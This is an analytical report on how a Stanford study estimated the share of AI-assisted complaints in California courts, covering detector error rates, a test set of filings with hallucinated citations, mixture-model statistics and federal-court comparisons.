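Not all of these results are fully independent of the detectors' makers. Jenna Russell is an author of *IdeaLens* and the Pangram 4 report, and Mohit Iyyer is an author of *IdeaLens* and the EditLens paper. Pangram also gave research credits to the *IdeaLens* and *SnapJudge* teams. Even so, *IdeaLens* reports higher error rates than Pangram does, with a false positive rate of 0.3%, about 70 times the company's figure, and a miss rate of 2.7%, about eight times the company's. The test texts were different, so Pangram's figures may still be right for the texts it used.

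Some of the evidence critics cite against detectors applies less to current ones. Georgetown Law points to a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. In *IdeaLens*, Pangram 4 still caught 95.1% of AI texts after the paraphrasing program DIPPER reworded them.

### Why these rates may not hold for complaints

A given threshold may wrongly flag human-written complaints more often than other human writing because complaints contain boilerplate. In published tests, false positive rates varied even among general texts. *IdeaLens* set the threshold for EditLens so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human-written web documents. The same threshold wrongly flagged only 0.2% of human-written texts in the 19 test sets. On other texts, the rate could have been higher than 1%.

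Detection rates can shift much further from one kind of text to another. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, *SnapJudge* found that EditLens caught 99.5% of the AI texts in MIRAGE, a general-purpose test set, and 96.4% of AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers. It caught only 24.5% of AI-written prose from mathematical papers. A researcher who assumed the peer review rate held for all scientific writing would have expected about four times as many detections in the mathematical prose. Pangram 4's detection rate also varies. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that it detected 70.8% of AI texts in a non-English test set.

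Most of the published rates were also measured on texts that are either fully human or fully AI-written, and many complaints may be neither. A plaintiff might give a chatbot a detailed account of what happened and ask it to write the complaint. *IdeaLens* tested something similar by having language models write documents from full human outlines, and Pangram 4 flagged 92.4% of the results. Another might write the complaint and ask the chatbot to rephrase it. Pangram 4 flagged 42.8% of the paraphrased human documents in one test set. The detection rate for AI-assisted complaints therefore depends on what people ask chatbots to do, which the researchers can't observe.

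The wrong detection rate can badly distort the estimate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 complaints are AI-assisted, mostly through rephrasing, and the detector catches half of them and raises no false alarms, so it flags 200. A researcher who assumed the 97.3% detection rate for fully AI-written documents would estimate that about 206 complaints were AI-assisted, roughly half the true number.

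## Building a test set from filings with fake citations

To choose well between detector settings, a researcher has to test them on filings of known origin. Human-written filings are easy to find from before ChatGPT's release. *The New Pro Se* (2026), the study of federal complaints that built its own index of AI style, used complaints from that period to set its threshold.

Researchers can use old filings to measure a detector's false positive rate, but not its detection rate. Suppose a detector flags 2% of the complaints from 2019 and 22% of those from 2026. About 20% of the 2026 complaints are AI-assisted if the detector catches every such complaint, but about 42% are if it catches only half. To estimate the detection rate, researchers also need filings known to contain AI-assisted text, but filers rarely say whether they used a chatbot.

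The Stanford team built its test set, PhantomDocket, from filings that people had actually submitted. It took known AI text from documented hallucination cases, in which a mistake had revealed the use of AI, and added control filings for comparison. Detector makers have language models write test reviews and essays, but doing the same for complaints would require researchers to guess what real plaintiffs type into a chatbot and how much of the answer they change. Georgetown Law had criticized an earlier federal study for relying on a test of Pangram that included no legal text, and PhantomDocket at least meets that objection.

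### Charlotin's database

The known AI filings come from Damien Charlotin's database. In April 2025, while discussing the limits of language models in law, he noticed how little data there was on hallucinations and began collecting court decisions about them. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and that he had identified 2,334 by November 23, 2026. The total was 1,455 in mid-May. His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

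A case enters the database only if a court or tribunal discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin includes some decisions as exceptions when somebody alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and calls this "a judgment call on my part".

"Hallucinated material" includes invented cases, false quotations, non-existent statutes and exhibits, and real cases that a party misdescribed. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counts 2,203 matters in the database and reports that in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Many of those 933 presumably also involve invented cases.

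Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database's entries on October 12, 2026 and counted 1,492 from the United States. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The remaining 20 or so involved judges, prosecutors, expert witnesses and others. The lawyers' entries most often involved contract disputes, followed by tort, civil rights and employment cases.

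Most of the entries are also recent. Vaquill found only 4 US entries involving lawyers from 2023 and 14 from 2024, compared with 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. That suits a study whose main result is about 2026. The database has very few examples for testing a detector on lawyers' filings from 2023 and 2024, when language models wrote differently from today's.

### From decisions to filings

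Charlotin collects decisions, but the researchers needed the filings that contained the fake citations to test a detector, so they had to look for each one in the court record. Some entries have no such filing. In one from Quebec, the hallucinated authorities were in an arbitrator's award, and in one from India they were in a tribunal's order.

According to Focal News, the researchers collected nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June 2026. The test set could therefore contain most of the US cases available in the spring, or a selection from a later, longer list. The two figures don't correspond exactly, because a single decision can deal with several filings.

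Stanford HAI describes the controls only as "carefully crafted". Its announcement and the press coverage do not give the number of controls or explain how the researchers matched them to the hallucination filings or obtained and cleaned the text. The controls presumably include filings from before ChatGPT, because ScoreMix compares new filings with filings from that period.

The matching matters because a detector can seem to recognise AI when it is picking up some other difference between the two groups. Suppose that 60% of the hallucination filings came from self-represented litigants and nearly all the controls came from law firms. A detector could then do well on the test just by recognising which filings were written without a lawyer. On real complaints, it would flag self-represented plaintiffs who had written every word themselves. The researchers most needed to avoid this mistake,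 since the study found the steepest rise among self-represented litigants. Differences in document type can cause the same problem. If the hallucination filings were briefs full of case citations and the controls were complaints with none, the detector would treat citations as a sign of AI.

The human-written examples can't come from the same period as the filings with fake citations, because a 2026 filing without a fake citation may still be AI-assisted. Only old filings are safe as human examples. Other changes since then, such as a new statute or a revised court form, can therefore look like signs of AI. One check is to run the detector on two sets of old filings, say from 2016 and 2021. If the rate of AI text it reports rises markedly between those years, it is picking up something other than AI.

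A set of this size is large enough to estimate error rates fairly precisely. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a detector caught 700 of 1,000 known AI filings, its 70% detection rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If it wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 controls, the true false positive rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. These margins account only for chance, not for the possibility that the filings are the wrong ones to test on.

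### How Pangram and EditLens did

HAI reports its poor results for Pangram and EditLens together and doesn't say which one failed and which responded to tuning. Access may explain the difference, since anyone can retrain the open version of EditLens, but outside users of Pangram can only reinterpret the scores it returns.

HAI, KQED and Focal News report that the detectors did badly on legal filings before tuning, but give no detection rate or false positive rate for either one on PhantomDocket, before or after. Without those rates, readers can't tell how much the tuning helped. A detector that went from catching 20% of the AI filings to 90% would support a much firmer estimate than one that went from 20% to 50%.

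"Tuning" can mean moving the threshold or training the detector further on the new material. If the researchers trained it further, they would have to test it on filings held out from training, because a detector can memorise what it has seen. It would be safer to keep all of a person's filings in the same portion, either training or test, because some people appear more than once. The entry for *Hill v. Workday*, for example, has "(2)" after its name, apparently because Charlotin had already listed an earlier decision in the case. A random split could put one of a person's filings in each portion, and the detector could then score well by recognising that person's style.

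### Did AI produce the fake citations?

HAI's premise is that "we *know* AI must have been used" in these cases because the mistakes are so bad. The premise is plainly right for some of them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

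Few entries are that well documented. In a May 2026 copy of the database, the 50 newest entries cover decisions from April 22 to May 6. Charlotin lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 42 of them, which seems to mean that nobody named a tool and that the errors suggest AI use. In Vaquill's larger count, 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" and another 145 list it as "Unidentified".

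In such cases the court usually inferred, as HAI does, that a language model must have produced the citation because it was fake. The court's view therefore adds little independent support to the researchers' label. Sometimes the court was unsure. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023), the Supreme Court of Western Australia wrote that Nash had prepared the case himself but "may have had some assistance with later submissions", perhaps from an AI program such as ChatGPT. In a Texas case from April 2026, a concurring judge wrote only that the quotations strongly appeared to be AI fabrications.

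People sometimes deny using AI. On December 4, 2026, two weeks after HAI announced the study, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith* on a brief that cited two non-existent cases. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain them, but said that she had not used generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine where the citations came from, but a commercial tracker unconnected with Charlotin still listed the case as an AI incident. The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, and it is hard to think of many other sources of fake citations, though one is another person's document. In a Georgia murder appeal, Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge under "Party Using AI", but a judge who adopts a prosecutor's draft can repeat its fake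 citations without using AI.

The premise is weaker for filings that don't cite invented cases. In 6 of the 50 entries, the only listed errors are false quotations or misdescriptions of real cases. Lawyers made both kinds of error long before 2022. The researchers could have excluded such filings by accepting only those that cite invented cases, and Focal News's reference to "fake citations" suggests they may have.

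A few wrong labels would have a limited effect on the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 supposed AI filings were really written by humans, and the detector catches 80% of AI filings and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It would flag about 762 of the 1,000, so its detection rate would appear to be 76% instead of 80%, and the estimated prevalence would be slightly too high. The doubtful entries justify removing some filings from the set but not rejecting the approach.

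### Careless and careful users

A filing gets into PhantomDocket only if the person who submitted it failed to check it. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that lawyers keep submitting such filings despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Someone who doesn't check the citations may well paste in the rest of the chatbot's answer unchanged. A careful lawyer who uses the same chatbot checks the cases, cuts the padding and rewrites the argument, so less of the chatbot's wording remains.

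A detector should therefore catch more of the careless filings than of the careful ones. If the researchers apply the detection rate from PhantomDocket to all complaints, they will undercount the AI-assisted complaints that the detector misses, and their overall estimate will be too low. Wrong labels push the estimate in the opposite direction, but probably by less, because only a small minority of the labels look doubtful, while everyone in the test set was careless about citations.

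HAI calls its estimates "conservative". ScoreMix looks for similarity to the hallucinated filings, so it may miss a complaint that a lawyer drafted with a chatbot and then thoroughly rewrote. This makes the estimates reasonable as a lower bound, but they could also rise partly because users become less careful, or fall because users learn to edit.

The test set may also overrepresent weaker language models. Robert reports that the number of cases in the database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and that Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If Charlotin is right, people who use the best current models will rarely appear in the database, and a detector tuned on it will be best at recognising the writing of weaker ones. However, Demir cites research in which hallucination rates did not fall consistently over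 eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

The mix of lawyers and self-represented litigants could also distort the result. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the AI filings by self-represented litigants and 60% of those by lawyers. With the mix in Vaquill's count, it would catch 78% overall. If 30% of lawyers' complaints were AI-assisted and there were no false alarms, the detector would flag 18% of lawyers' complaints. Dividing that by the 78% average would give an estimate of 23% instead of the true 30%. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the detection rate separately for each group, and the database has enough recent filings from both to do so.

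### Briefs and complaints

The study's results concern complaints, but hallucinated citations mostly appear in briefs, which argue from precedent and so give a language model many more chances to invent a case. In *Mata*, the lawyers cited the fake cases in their response to a motion to dismiss, filed well after the complaint.

Of the 50 newest entries in the May copy of the database, 46 are American, with 34 from federal courts and 12 from state courts. All 12 state entries come from appellate courts, where parties file briefs and petitions, not complaints. The 50 entries cover only two weeks of decisions, and state trial courts do appear elsewhere in the database, as in a 2023 entry from Maine. But if the sample is typical, few entries in the database involve complaints filed in the kind of court that the Stanford team studied.

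The researchers can still measure false positives by running a detector on complaints filed in the same county courts before ChatGPT's release, since every flag will be an error. HAI found almost no AI-assisted drafting in 2022, which suggests false positives were rare, because nearly all complaints from that year predate ChatGPT and a detector that mistook boilerplate for AI text would have flagged many of them. That evidence is weaker if the researchers also used those complaints as the human reference for ScoreMix, because the method would then produce a figure near zero partly by design.

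No similar shortcut exists for the detection rate. A detector that can identify chatbot-written arguments about precedent may miss a chatbot-written account of a car accident or an unpaid deposit. It could also do better on complaints than on briefs, if chatbot-written stories are more distinctive than chatbot-written arguments. Researchers could test this by having several language models draft new complaints from the facts in old ones, then comparing the detector's results on these drafts with its results on PhantomDocket. The drafts would be artificial, but they would be complaints. The announcement and the news reports don't mention such a test.

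### Filings that are only partly AI-written

A fake citation is evidence that a language model supplied the citation, but much weaker evidence that one wrote the text around it. Several lawyers in the database got their fake cases from legal research products rather than a general chatbot. In *Hill v. Workday* the tool was CoCounsel, and in a Los Angeles case from the same day it was a LexisNexis AI assistant. Vaquill found that of the 117 lawyers' entries that name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Demir describes an October 2026 federal case in which the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

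If a lawyer asks an AI tool for supporting cases but writes the argument alone, the brief can contain a hallucinated citation in mostly human prose. It may still count as AI-assisted under the study's broad definition, but a detector that relies on wording will probably classify it as human. Each such filing lowers the measured detection rate, even though it shows little about how well the detector recognises AI prose. That would raise the prevalence estimate and partly offset the effect of careless users. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without knowing how many of the nearly 1,000 filings are of this kind.

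In tests on other kinds of text, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that detectors flagged documents more often as the AI-written share increased. A single detection rate for PhantomDocket is therefore an average over filings with very different amounts of AI text, and it applies to complaints only if they have a similar mix.

Partly AI-written filings cause a further problem if the researchers trained a detector on them. A detector that processes a long brief in segments needs a label for each training segment, and the easiest way to label them is to use the label of the whole filing. If a chatbot wrote three of a brief's 20 segments, the other 17, including the caption, the standard paragraphs and the lawyer's own account of the case, would go into the training data as examples of AI writing. With enough such mistakes, the detector would learn to treat ordinary legal phrases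 as signs of AI, unless they appeared just as often in the controls.

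## Turning detector scores into a share of filings

ScoreMix uses the detector scores of new complaints to estimate prevalence, which Stanford HAI describes as the share of filings that resemble the hallucinated filings more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT. Judging by its name and HAI's description, ScoreMix appears to be a mixture model, a standard statistical method for estimating how much of a combined group comes from each of two sources. HAI doesn't give a formula, so the equations below are for the general method and may differ in detail from ScoreMix. The worked examples use invented numbers.

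### Correcting the share that one threshold flags

The simplest correction needs only one threshold. A detector flags some complaints because they contain AI-assisted text and others by mistake, so:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

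The subtraction in the numerator removes the flags that would appear even if people had written every complaint. The division corrects for the AI-assisted complaints that the detector misses. The detector in the first invented example catches 80% of AI-assisted complaints, wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and flags 27.5% overall. The formula gives 22.5/75, which is the true share of 30%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

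The formula can give the same true share even if one detector flags 10% of the Santa Clara complaints at a strict setting and 98% at a lax one. Suppose the strict setting catches 28% of AI-assisted complaints and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, while the lax setting catches every AI-assisted complaint but wrongly flags 97% of human-written ones. After correction, both settings give a true share of one third, since (10 − 1)/(28 − 1) = 9/27 and (98 − 97)/(100 − 97) = 1/3.

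In practice the lax setting would be nearly useless. If its false positive rate were really 96%, the estimate would rise from 33% to 50%. The same one-point error at the strict setting would move the estimate only from 33% to 36%. The formula divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate, so a small gap magnifies any error in the numerator.

The detection and false-alarm rates have to come from the same kind of text as the new filings. Suppose Pangram 4 flagged 10% of a collection of mathematical proofs and raised no false alarms. The corrected share of AI-drafted proofs would be 31% with the detection rate *SnapJudge* measured on proofs, but 10% with the rate Pangram's maker reports for general text.

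Some researchers subtract the pre-AI flag rate but do not divide by a detection rate. *The New Pro Se*, for example, reported a net increase of 9.8% in flagged federal complaints since the arrival of generative AI. Converting that increase into a share of AI-assisted complaints would require a detection rate, and the paper presents its measure only as a proxy for visible AI style. If the detector's false positive rate has stayed the same, the true share must be at least as large as the increase, because a detector can catch at most 100% of AI-assisted text.

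### Using the whole range of scores

A threshold throws information away. It treats a complaint that barely exceeds it like one with the highest possible score. A mixture model uses all the scores:

p(s) = π·a(s) + (1 − π)·h(s)

Here p(s) is the share of new complaints with score s, a(s) is the share of known AI filings with that score, and h(s) is the share of earlier human-written filings with it. The unknown is π, the share of new complaints that contain AI-assisted text. A researcher measures the other three quantities and looks for the value of π that makes the two sides of the equation match.

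The following example sorts scores into three bands. Its last three rows show what the new complaints would look like under different values of π.

| | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier human-written filings | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Known AI filings | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| New complaints | 55.5% | 20.25% | 24.25% |
| Predicted if π = 20% | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| Predicted if π = 35% | 55.5% | 20.25% | 24.25% |
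| Predicted if π = 50% | 45% | 22.5% | 32.5% |

A share of 35% exactly reproduces the mix of scores in the new complaints. Counting only high scores would understate the share at 24%, and counting middle and high scores would overstate it at 44.5%. The threshold correction gives 35% in both cases. The calculation is (24.25 − 5)/(60 − 5) when only high scores are flagged, and (44.5 − 20)/(90 − 20) when middle scores are flagged as well.

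Real scores never fit this neatly, so researchers usually choose π by maximum likelihood. For each candidate value of π, a computer works out how probable each new complaint's score would be, takes the logarithm of each probability and adds up the results:

L(π) = Σ log[π·a(sᵢ) + (1 − π)·h(sᵢ)]

The estimate is the value of π with the highest total. Scores much more common in one reference group than in the other affect it strongly, while scores about equally common in both hardly affect it.

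Using the full mixture gives a slightly more precise estimate than using a single threshold. In the example, with 2,000 new complaints and exactly known reference groups, flagging only high scores would give a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, flagging middle scores too would give 3.1, and using the full mixture would give 2.9. The lower threshold is more precise than the higher one even though it wrongly flags 20% of human-written filings.

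That would be a terrible threshold for accusing anybody. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions first decide what error rate they can tolerate, and they call a false positive rate of 0.5% or less a stringent limit. Such a limit protects individuals, but it may be stricter than necessary for estimating a share, since a researcher who knows the false positive rate well can subtract the expected false positives.

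HAI's description could also mean that ScoreMix checks whether each filing is closer to the hallucinated filings or to the older ones, then counts those closer to the hallucinated ones. In the example, middle scores are twice as common among AI filings as among human ones, so this count would include them and come to 44.5%. It would come to 20% even if people had written all the complaints without AI. HAI reports a share near zero for 2022, which a plain count could produce only if the detector separated the two groups far better than in the example. HAI also says that ScoreMix calibrates detector outputs. A mixture correction therefore seems more likely.

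### Earlier estimates for whole collections

Researchers estimated AI use across whole collections of text before anyone tried it on state court filings. The main precedent is a method that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for peer reviews at AI conferences. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how the team had a language model write a matching set of reviews from the same instructions that human reviewers receive. The team then estimated how often each word appears in the human reviews and in the AI reviews. It tested the method on artificial collections with a known share of AI reviews before applying it to real ones. The team estimated the share for a whole collection, rather than classifying each review and counting the results, because detectors had proved unstable.

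The formula is the same as above, but uses words instead of detector scores. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) calculate, for each word, the shares of human-written and AI-generated sentences that contain it. If "furthermore" occurred in 1% of human sentences and 4% of AI sentences, its presence would multiply the odds that a sentence was AI-generated by four. The method combines this evidence across all the words in each sentence, then finds the mix of human and AI text that best fits all the sentences.

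This usually yields a share of sentences, whereas ScoreMix reports a share of filings. If 35% of complaints contained AI-assisted text and a chatbot had written half the sentences in each, AI would have written about 17.5% of all sentences, assuming complaints of equal length. Both figures would be correct, but a comparison of a court study with a study of scientific papers has to account for the difference.

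The method spread quickly. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) notes that Liang and colleagues applied it to more than a million scientific papers and found a steady increase in AI use in abstracts and introductions. The paper describes the method as preferable to lists of telltale words, which critics consider arbitrary, and to detectors, whose accuracy falls when people edit the text. ScoreMix, by contrast, works from detector scores. This is an advantage for legal text because a detector can respond to more than the frequency of single words, but ScoreMix can separate the two groups only as well as the detector does.

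Zheng and colleagues argue that estimates for a whole collection are more robust than judgements about single texts, but errors in the same direction do not cancel out. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of projects funded by Japanese research grants, tested the word-based method on texts of known origin. The average estimate of AI use was 14.9% for entirely human-written texts and 88.8% for entirely AI-generated ones. The method separated the two groups well, but taking its output at face value would have meant reporting substantial AI use in the human-written texts.

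Part of the gap probably exists because an estimate for one text can't go below 0% or above 100%, so errors at either end can only move it toward the middle. Researchers can correct for the gap in the same way as for a threshold. For example, a raw average of 40% would become (40 − 14.9)/(88.8 − 14.9), or about 34%. "Calibrated" in HAI's phrase "calibrated, robust, and conservative" could refer to this kind of correction.

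### Why the estimate may be too low

A mixture model assumes that AI-assisted complaints among the new filings have the same spread of scores as the known AI filings. This assumption is doubtful for PhantomDocket, because careful users probably leave less of a chatbot's wording in their complaints than people who submitted fake citations did.

Suppose that 35% of new complaints are AI-assisted, as before, but that only 30% of these get high scores, 40% get middle scores and 30% get low ones. Of all new complaints, 62.5% would then get low scores, 23.75% middle scores and 13.75% high ones. Fitting the mixture with the original reference groups would give a share of about 20%, so the researcher would miss more than two in five of the AI-assisted complaints.

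There would be a warning in this case, because with a share of 20%, about 18% of complaints should get middle scores, well below the 23.75% in the data. The corrected estimates would also differ by threshold, with 16% for high scores alone and 25% for middle and high scores together. A gap this large means that at least one reference group is a poor match.

A good fit, however, doesn't prove that the reference groups are right. Suppose half of the AI-assisted complaints score exactly like the hallucinated filings, but lawyers rewrote the other half so thoroughly that they score exactly like older human-written complaints. The mixture would fit perfectly, but the estimate would be 17.5%, half the true share. No statistical test on the scores could reveal the error, because the rewritten complaints score the same as human-written ones.

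HAI probably calls the figure "conservative" because it is a lower bound on all AI-assisted drafting, though it may be a fair estimate of drafting that relies more heavily on AI.

The bound assumes that the hallucinated filings are at least as recognisable as ordinary AI-assisted complaints. This is likely but not certain, because some may contain little AI text besides the citations. If the detector caught 80% of AI-assisted complaints but its detection rate were measured as 60% on the hallucinated filings, a true share of 35% would be estimated as 48%, assuming 5% false positives.

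The size of the error can also change from year to year. If language models get better at mimicking human style, as KQED reports the researchers expect, the scores of new AI-assisted complaints will move towards h(s), while a(s) will still describe filings drafted by older models. The estimated share could then level off or fall even as more people use AI. Anyone who repeats the study later will need new examples of AI filings as well as new complaints.

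### Why the estimate may be too high

The other assumption is that human-written complaints from 2026 score like those from before ChatGPT. If human-written complaints have come to look more like AI writing, the mixture counts that change as AI use. This could happen if law firms adopted new templates, courts revised their forms, or people who read a lot of chatbot text started to write like it themselves.

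Suppose human-written complaints now get 70% low, 20% middle and 10% high scores, instead of 80%, 15% and 5%. The mixture estimate would be 11% if no complaints were AI-assisted, and 43% if the true share were 35%. The error is smaller in the second case because fewer complaints are human-written. This drift therefore causes the largest error when AI use is rare, and it could make the early part of a rise look steeper than it was.

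Drift could plausibly account for some percentage points of the estimate, but hardly for most of it. In the example, the share of human-written complaints with high scores would have to rise from 5% to 24.25%, nearly fivefold, to explain the new complaints' scores without any AI. HAI reports a rise from near zero to more than a third in four years, and legal boilerplate seldom changes that fast.

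A change in the mix of cases can have the same effect even if nobody writes differently. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written contract complaints and 12% of human-written employment complaints. If employment cases grew from 20% to 40% of filings, the overall false positive rate would rise from 4% to 6%. If the detector catches 60% of AI-drafted complaints and their true share is 35%, a researcher who still used 4% would estimate 37%, a small error for such a large change in the mix. Researchers can avoid this error by weighting the older complaints to match the 2026 mix of case types. The headline figure also leaves out debt collection, so a rise or fall in those cases can't shift the mix.

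Differences between groups of writers can matter more. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% across all older complaints but 15% for those from one group, say tenants who copied the same advice leaflet. If the detection rate is 60% and nobody in that group used AI, a researcher who applied the 5% rate would estimate that 18% of them did. Using the 15% rate from the group's own older complaints would give zero. The same error can affect the comparison between lawyers and self-represented litigants, who write differently with or without AI.

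*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) examines this problem in scientific writing. It estimates the share of AI-modified text in each combination of country and field twice, once with a baseline pooled from all groups and once with the group's own baseline. The difference shows how much the apparent AI use depends on the baseline. As a placebo test, the paper also runs the method on publications from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An estimate well above zero for any group would suggest a flaw in the baseline. Both tests would also suit court complaints, grouped by county or by whether the litigant had a lawyer.

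### Testing the method and stating the uncertainty

HAI calls its estimates "robust", which normally means that they change little when the researchers vary their choices. For a method like ScoreMix, these choices include the detector, the number of score bands, the years from which the older complaints come, and the hallucinated filings in the reference group. Doubts about the hallucinated filings would matter less if the estimate barely moved after the researchers removed all those by lawyers, or all those without an invented case.

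Another test is to build collections in which the share of AI-drafted filings is known, as Liang and colleagues did. A researcher could mix 350 hallucinated filings with 650 old complaints, leave all 1,000 out of the reference groups, and see whether the method returns 35%. Success would show that the calculation works and that the reference groups are large enough. The test couldn't establish that hallucinated filings resemble ordinary AI-assisted complaints, because the collection would contain no ordinary AI-assisted complaints.

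The margin of error has to include chance variation in the reference groups as well as in the new complaints. Focal News reports roughly 1,000 filings with fake citations. If each of the example's reference groups were that size, the margin for 2,000 new complaints would grow from 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points, giving a range of about 31% to 39%. For a subgroup of 100 complaints, the margin would be about 13 points. HAI gives no margin for its headline figure of "more than a third".

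Researchers often calculate such margins by bootstrapping. They draw filings at random from each group, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have new groups of the original sizes, and then recalculate the estimate. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and report the range that contains 95% of the results. With court filings, it is safer to draw whole law firms than single complaints, because a firm may build many complaints from one template. Treating those complaints as independent would make the range too narrow.

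These ranges account only for random variation, not for error from mismatched reference groups. In the examples above, mismatched groups gave estimates of 20% and 43%, both outside the range of 31% to 39%.

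## What the study found, and how federal-court estimates compare

The Stanford researchers found the largest change among people without lawyers. Focal News reports that the share of self-represented litigants' complaints in Santa Clara County with signs of AI use rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints in the county also showed signs of AI use.

| Complaints | Year | Share with signs of AI | Source |
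|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara, all examined | 2022 | Near zero | Stanford HAI |
| Santa Clara, all examined | 2026 | More than a third | Stanford HAI |
| Santa Clara, self-represented | 2024 | 19% | Focal News |
| Santa Clara, self-represented | 2026 | 72% | Focal News |
| Santa Clara, filed by lawyers | 2026 | About a third | Focal News |
| Santa Clara and San Francisco, without debt collection | 2026 | More than a third | KQED |

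Press coverage concentrates on two of the study's four courts, Santa Clara and San Francisco. The results describe the Bay Area, where people may have started using chatbots earlier than elsewhere.

Focal News reports the percentages without sample sizes or margins of error, but the increase among self-represented litigants is large enough that it would show even in small samples. If the researchers examined only 100 of these litigants' complaints from each year, the margin of error might be about 13 points either way, as in the earlier worked example. The 2024 share would then be between 6% and 32%, and the 2026 share between 59% and 85%.

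The jump would also remain large if the calibration were seriously flawed. If no self-represented litigant used AI in 2024, the whole 19% would be false positives from people whose own writing resembles a chatbot's. With the same error rate in 2026, the true share that year would still be at least (72 − 19)/(100 − 19), or about 65%.

The difference between the two groups in 2026 is less certain, because a detector is more likely to miss a chatbot's draft after a lawyer has rewritten it. The true share among lawyers could be well above a third.

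### How a 72% rate fits a total of just over a third

A total of "more than a third" may look too low when one group stands at 72%. It fits because lawyers file most complaints. If s is the share of complaints that self-represented litigants file, and 33% of lawyers' complaints show signs of AI, then:

total = s × 72% + (1 − s) × 33%

The values of s below are illustrations:

| Complaints filed by self-represented litigants | Total with signs of AI |
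|---|---|
| 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 50% | 53% |

The total would reach 40% if self-represented litigants filed about 18% of complaints. Few people would describe a share above 40% as "more than a third", so self-represented litigants probably filed fewer than one in five of the complaints examined. The share of civil cases in which somebody lacks a lawyer is much higher, but most of those people are defendants.

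By the same arithmetic, if 10% of complaints were self-represented, 1,000 complaints would include 72 AI-assisted ones from people without lawyers and 297 from lawyers. Lawyers would account for four in five AI-assisted complaints, even though self-represented litigants would be more than twice as likely to use AI.

The AI-assisted share may have risen to 72% because people who would have sued anyway started using chatbots, or because chatbots brought in people who would not otherwise have sued. Suppose there were 100 self-represented complaints in 2024, 19 of them AI-assisted. If the other 81 people had all kept writing unaided in 2026, the total would have had to grow to about 289 for the AI-assisted share to reach 72%.

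Growth on that scale seems unlikely. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts 31,478 self-represented cases in federal courts in fiscal year 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, an increase of about a third. At that rate, 100 complaints would become about 174 in two years. If 72% of those were AI-assisted, only 49 would be unaided, down from 81 of the original 100, so many people must have switched to AI even if many others were new to the courts. The Santa Clara numbers may have grown faster or more slowly than the federal ones.

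### Leaving out debt collection

Debt collection was probably excluded because a few companies file so many of these cases. Georgetown Law calls debt collection the fastest-growing type of case in America, says a handful of companies file most predatory debt suits, and cites evidence that corporate filers in state courts use AI.

With so few filers, one company's choice of template could swing the result for a whole county. Suppose 400 of 1,000 complaints are debt cases and 37% of the other 600 are AI-assisted. The overall share is then 22% if the debt collectors use templates from before ChatGPT, and 62% if they have had a chatbot revise them. Leaving out debt cases gives a steadier estimate of how plaintiffs in other disputes draft their complaints, but it also excludes what may be the largest corporate use of AI in these courts. The headline figure therefore doesn't measure how much AI-assisted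 text the courts receive in total.

### A count of federal complaints with Pangram

Shah and Levy had already looked for AI text in federal complaints. They sampled 200 complaints per year from 2019 to 2026, 1,600 in all, from the RECAP archive on CourtListener, a free public collection of federal court documents. For each draw, they picked a random day and then a random civil case from that day. They kept the first document in the case if its description matched "complaint" or "petition" and its file had at least 500 characters of text. They removed the header added by the courts' electronic filing system and sent the full text to Pangram.

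Shah and Levy counted a complaint as AI-generated if Pangram put the probability that AI had generated its contents above zero. The ranges below use the Wilson method, a standard formula for the margin of error on a percentage, as do the study's error bars.

| Year | Complaints flagged | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
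| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0% to 15.5% |
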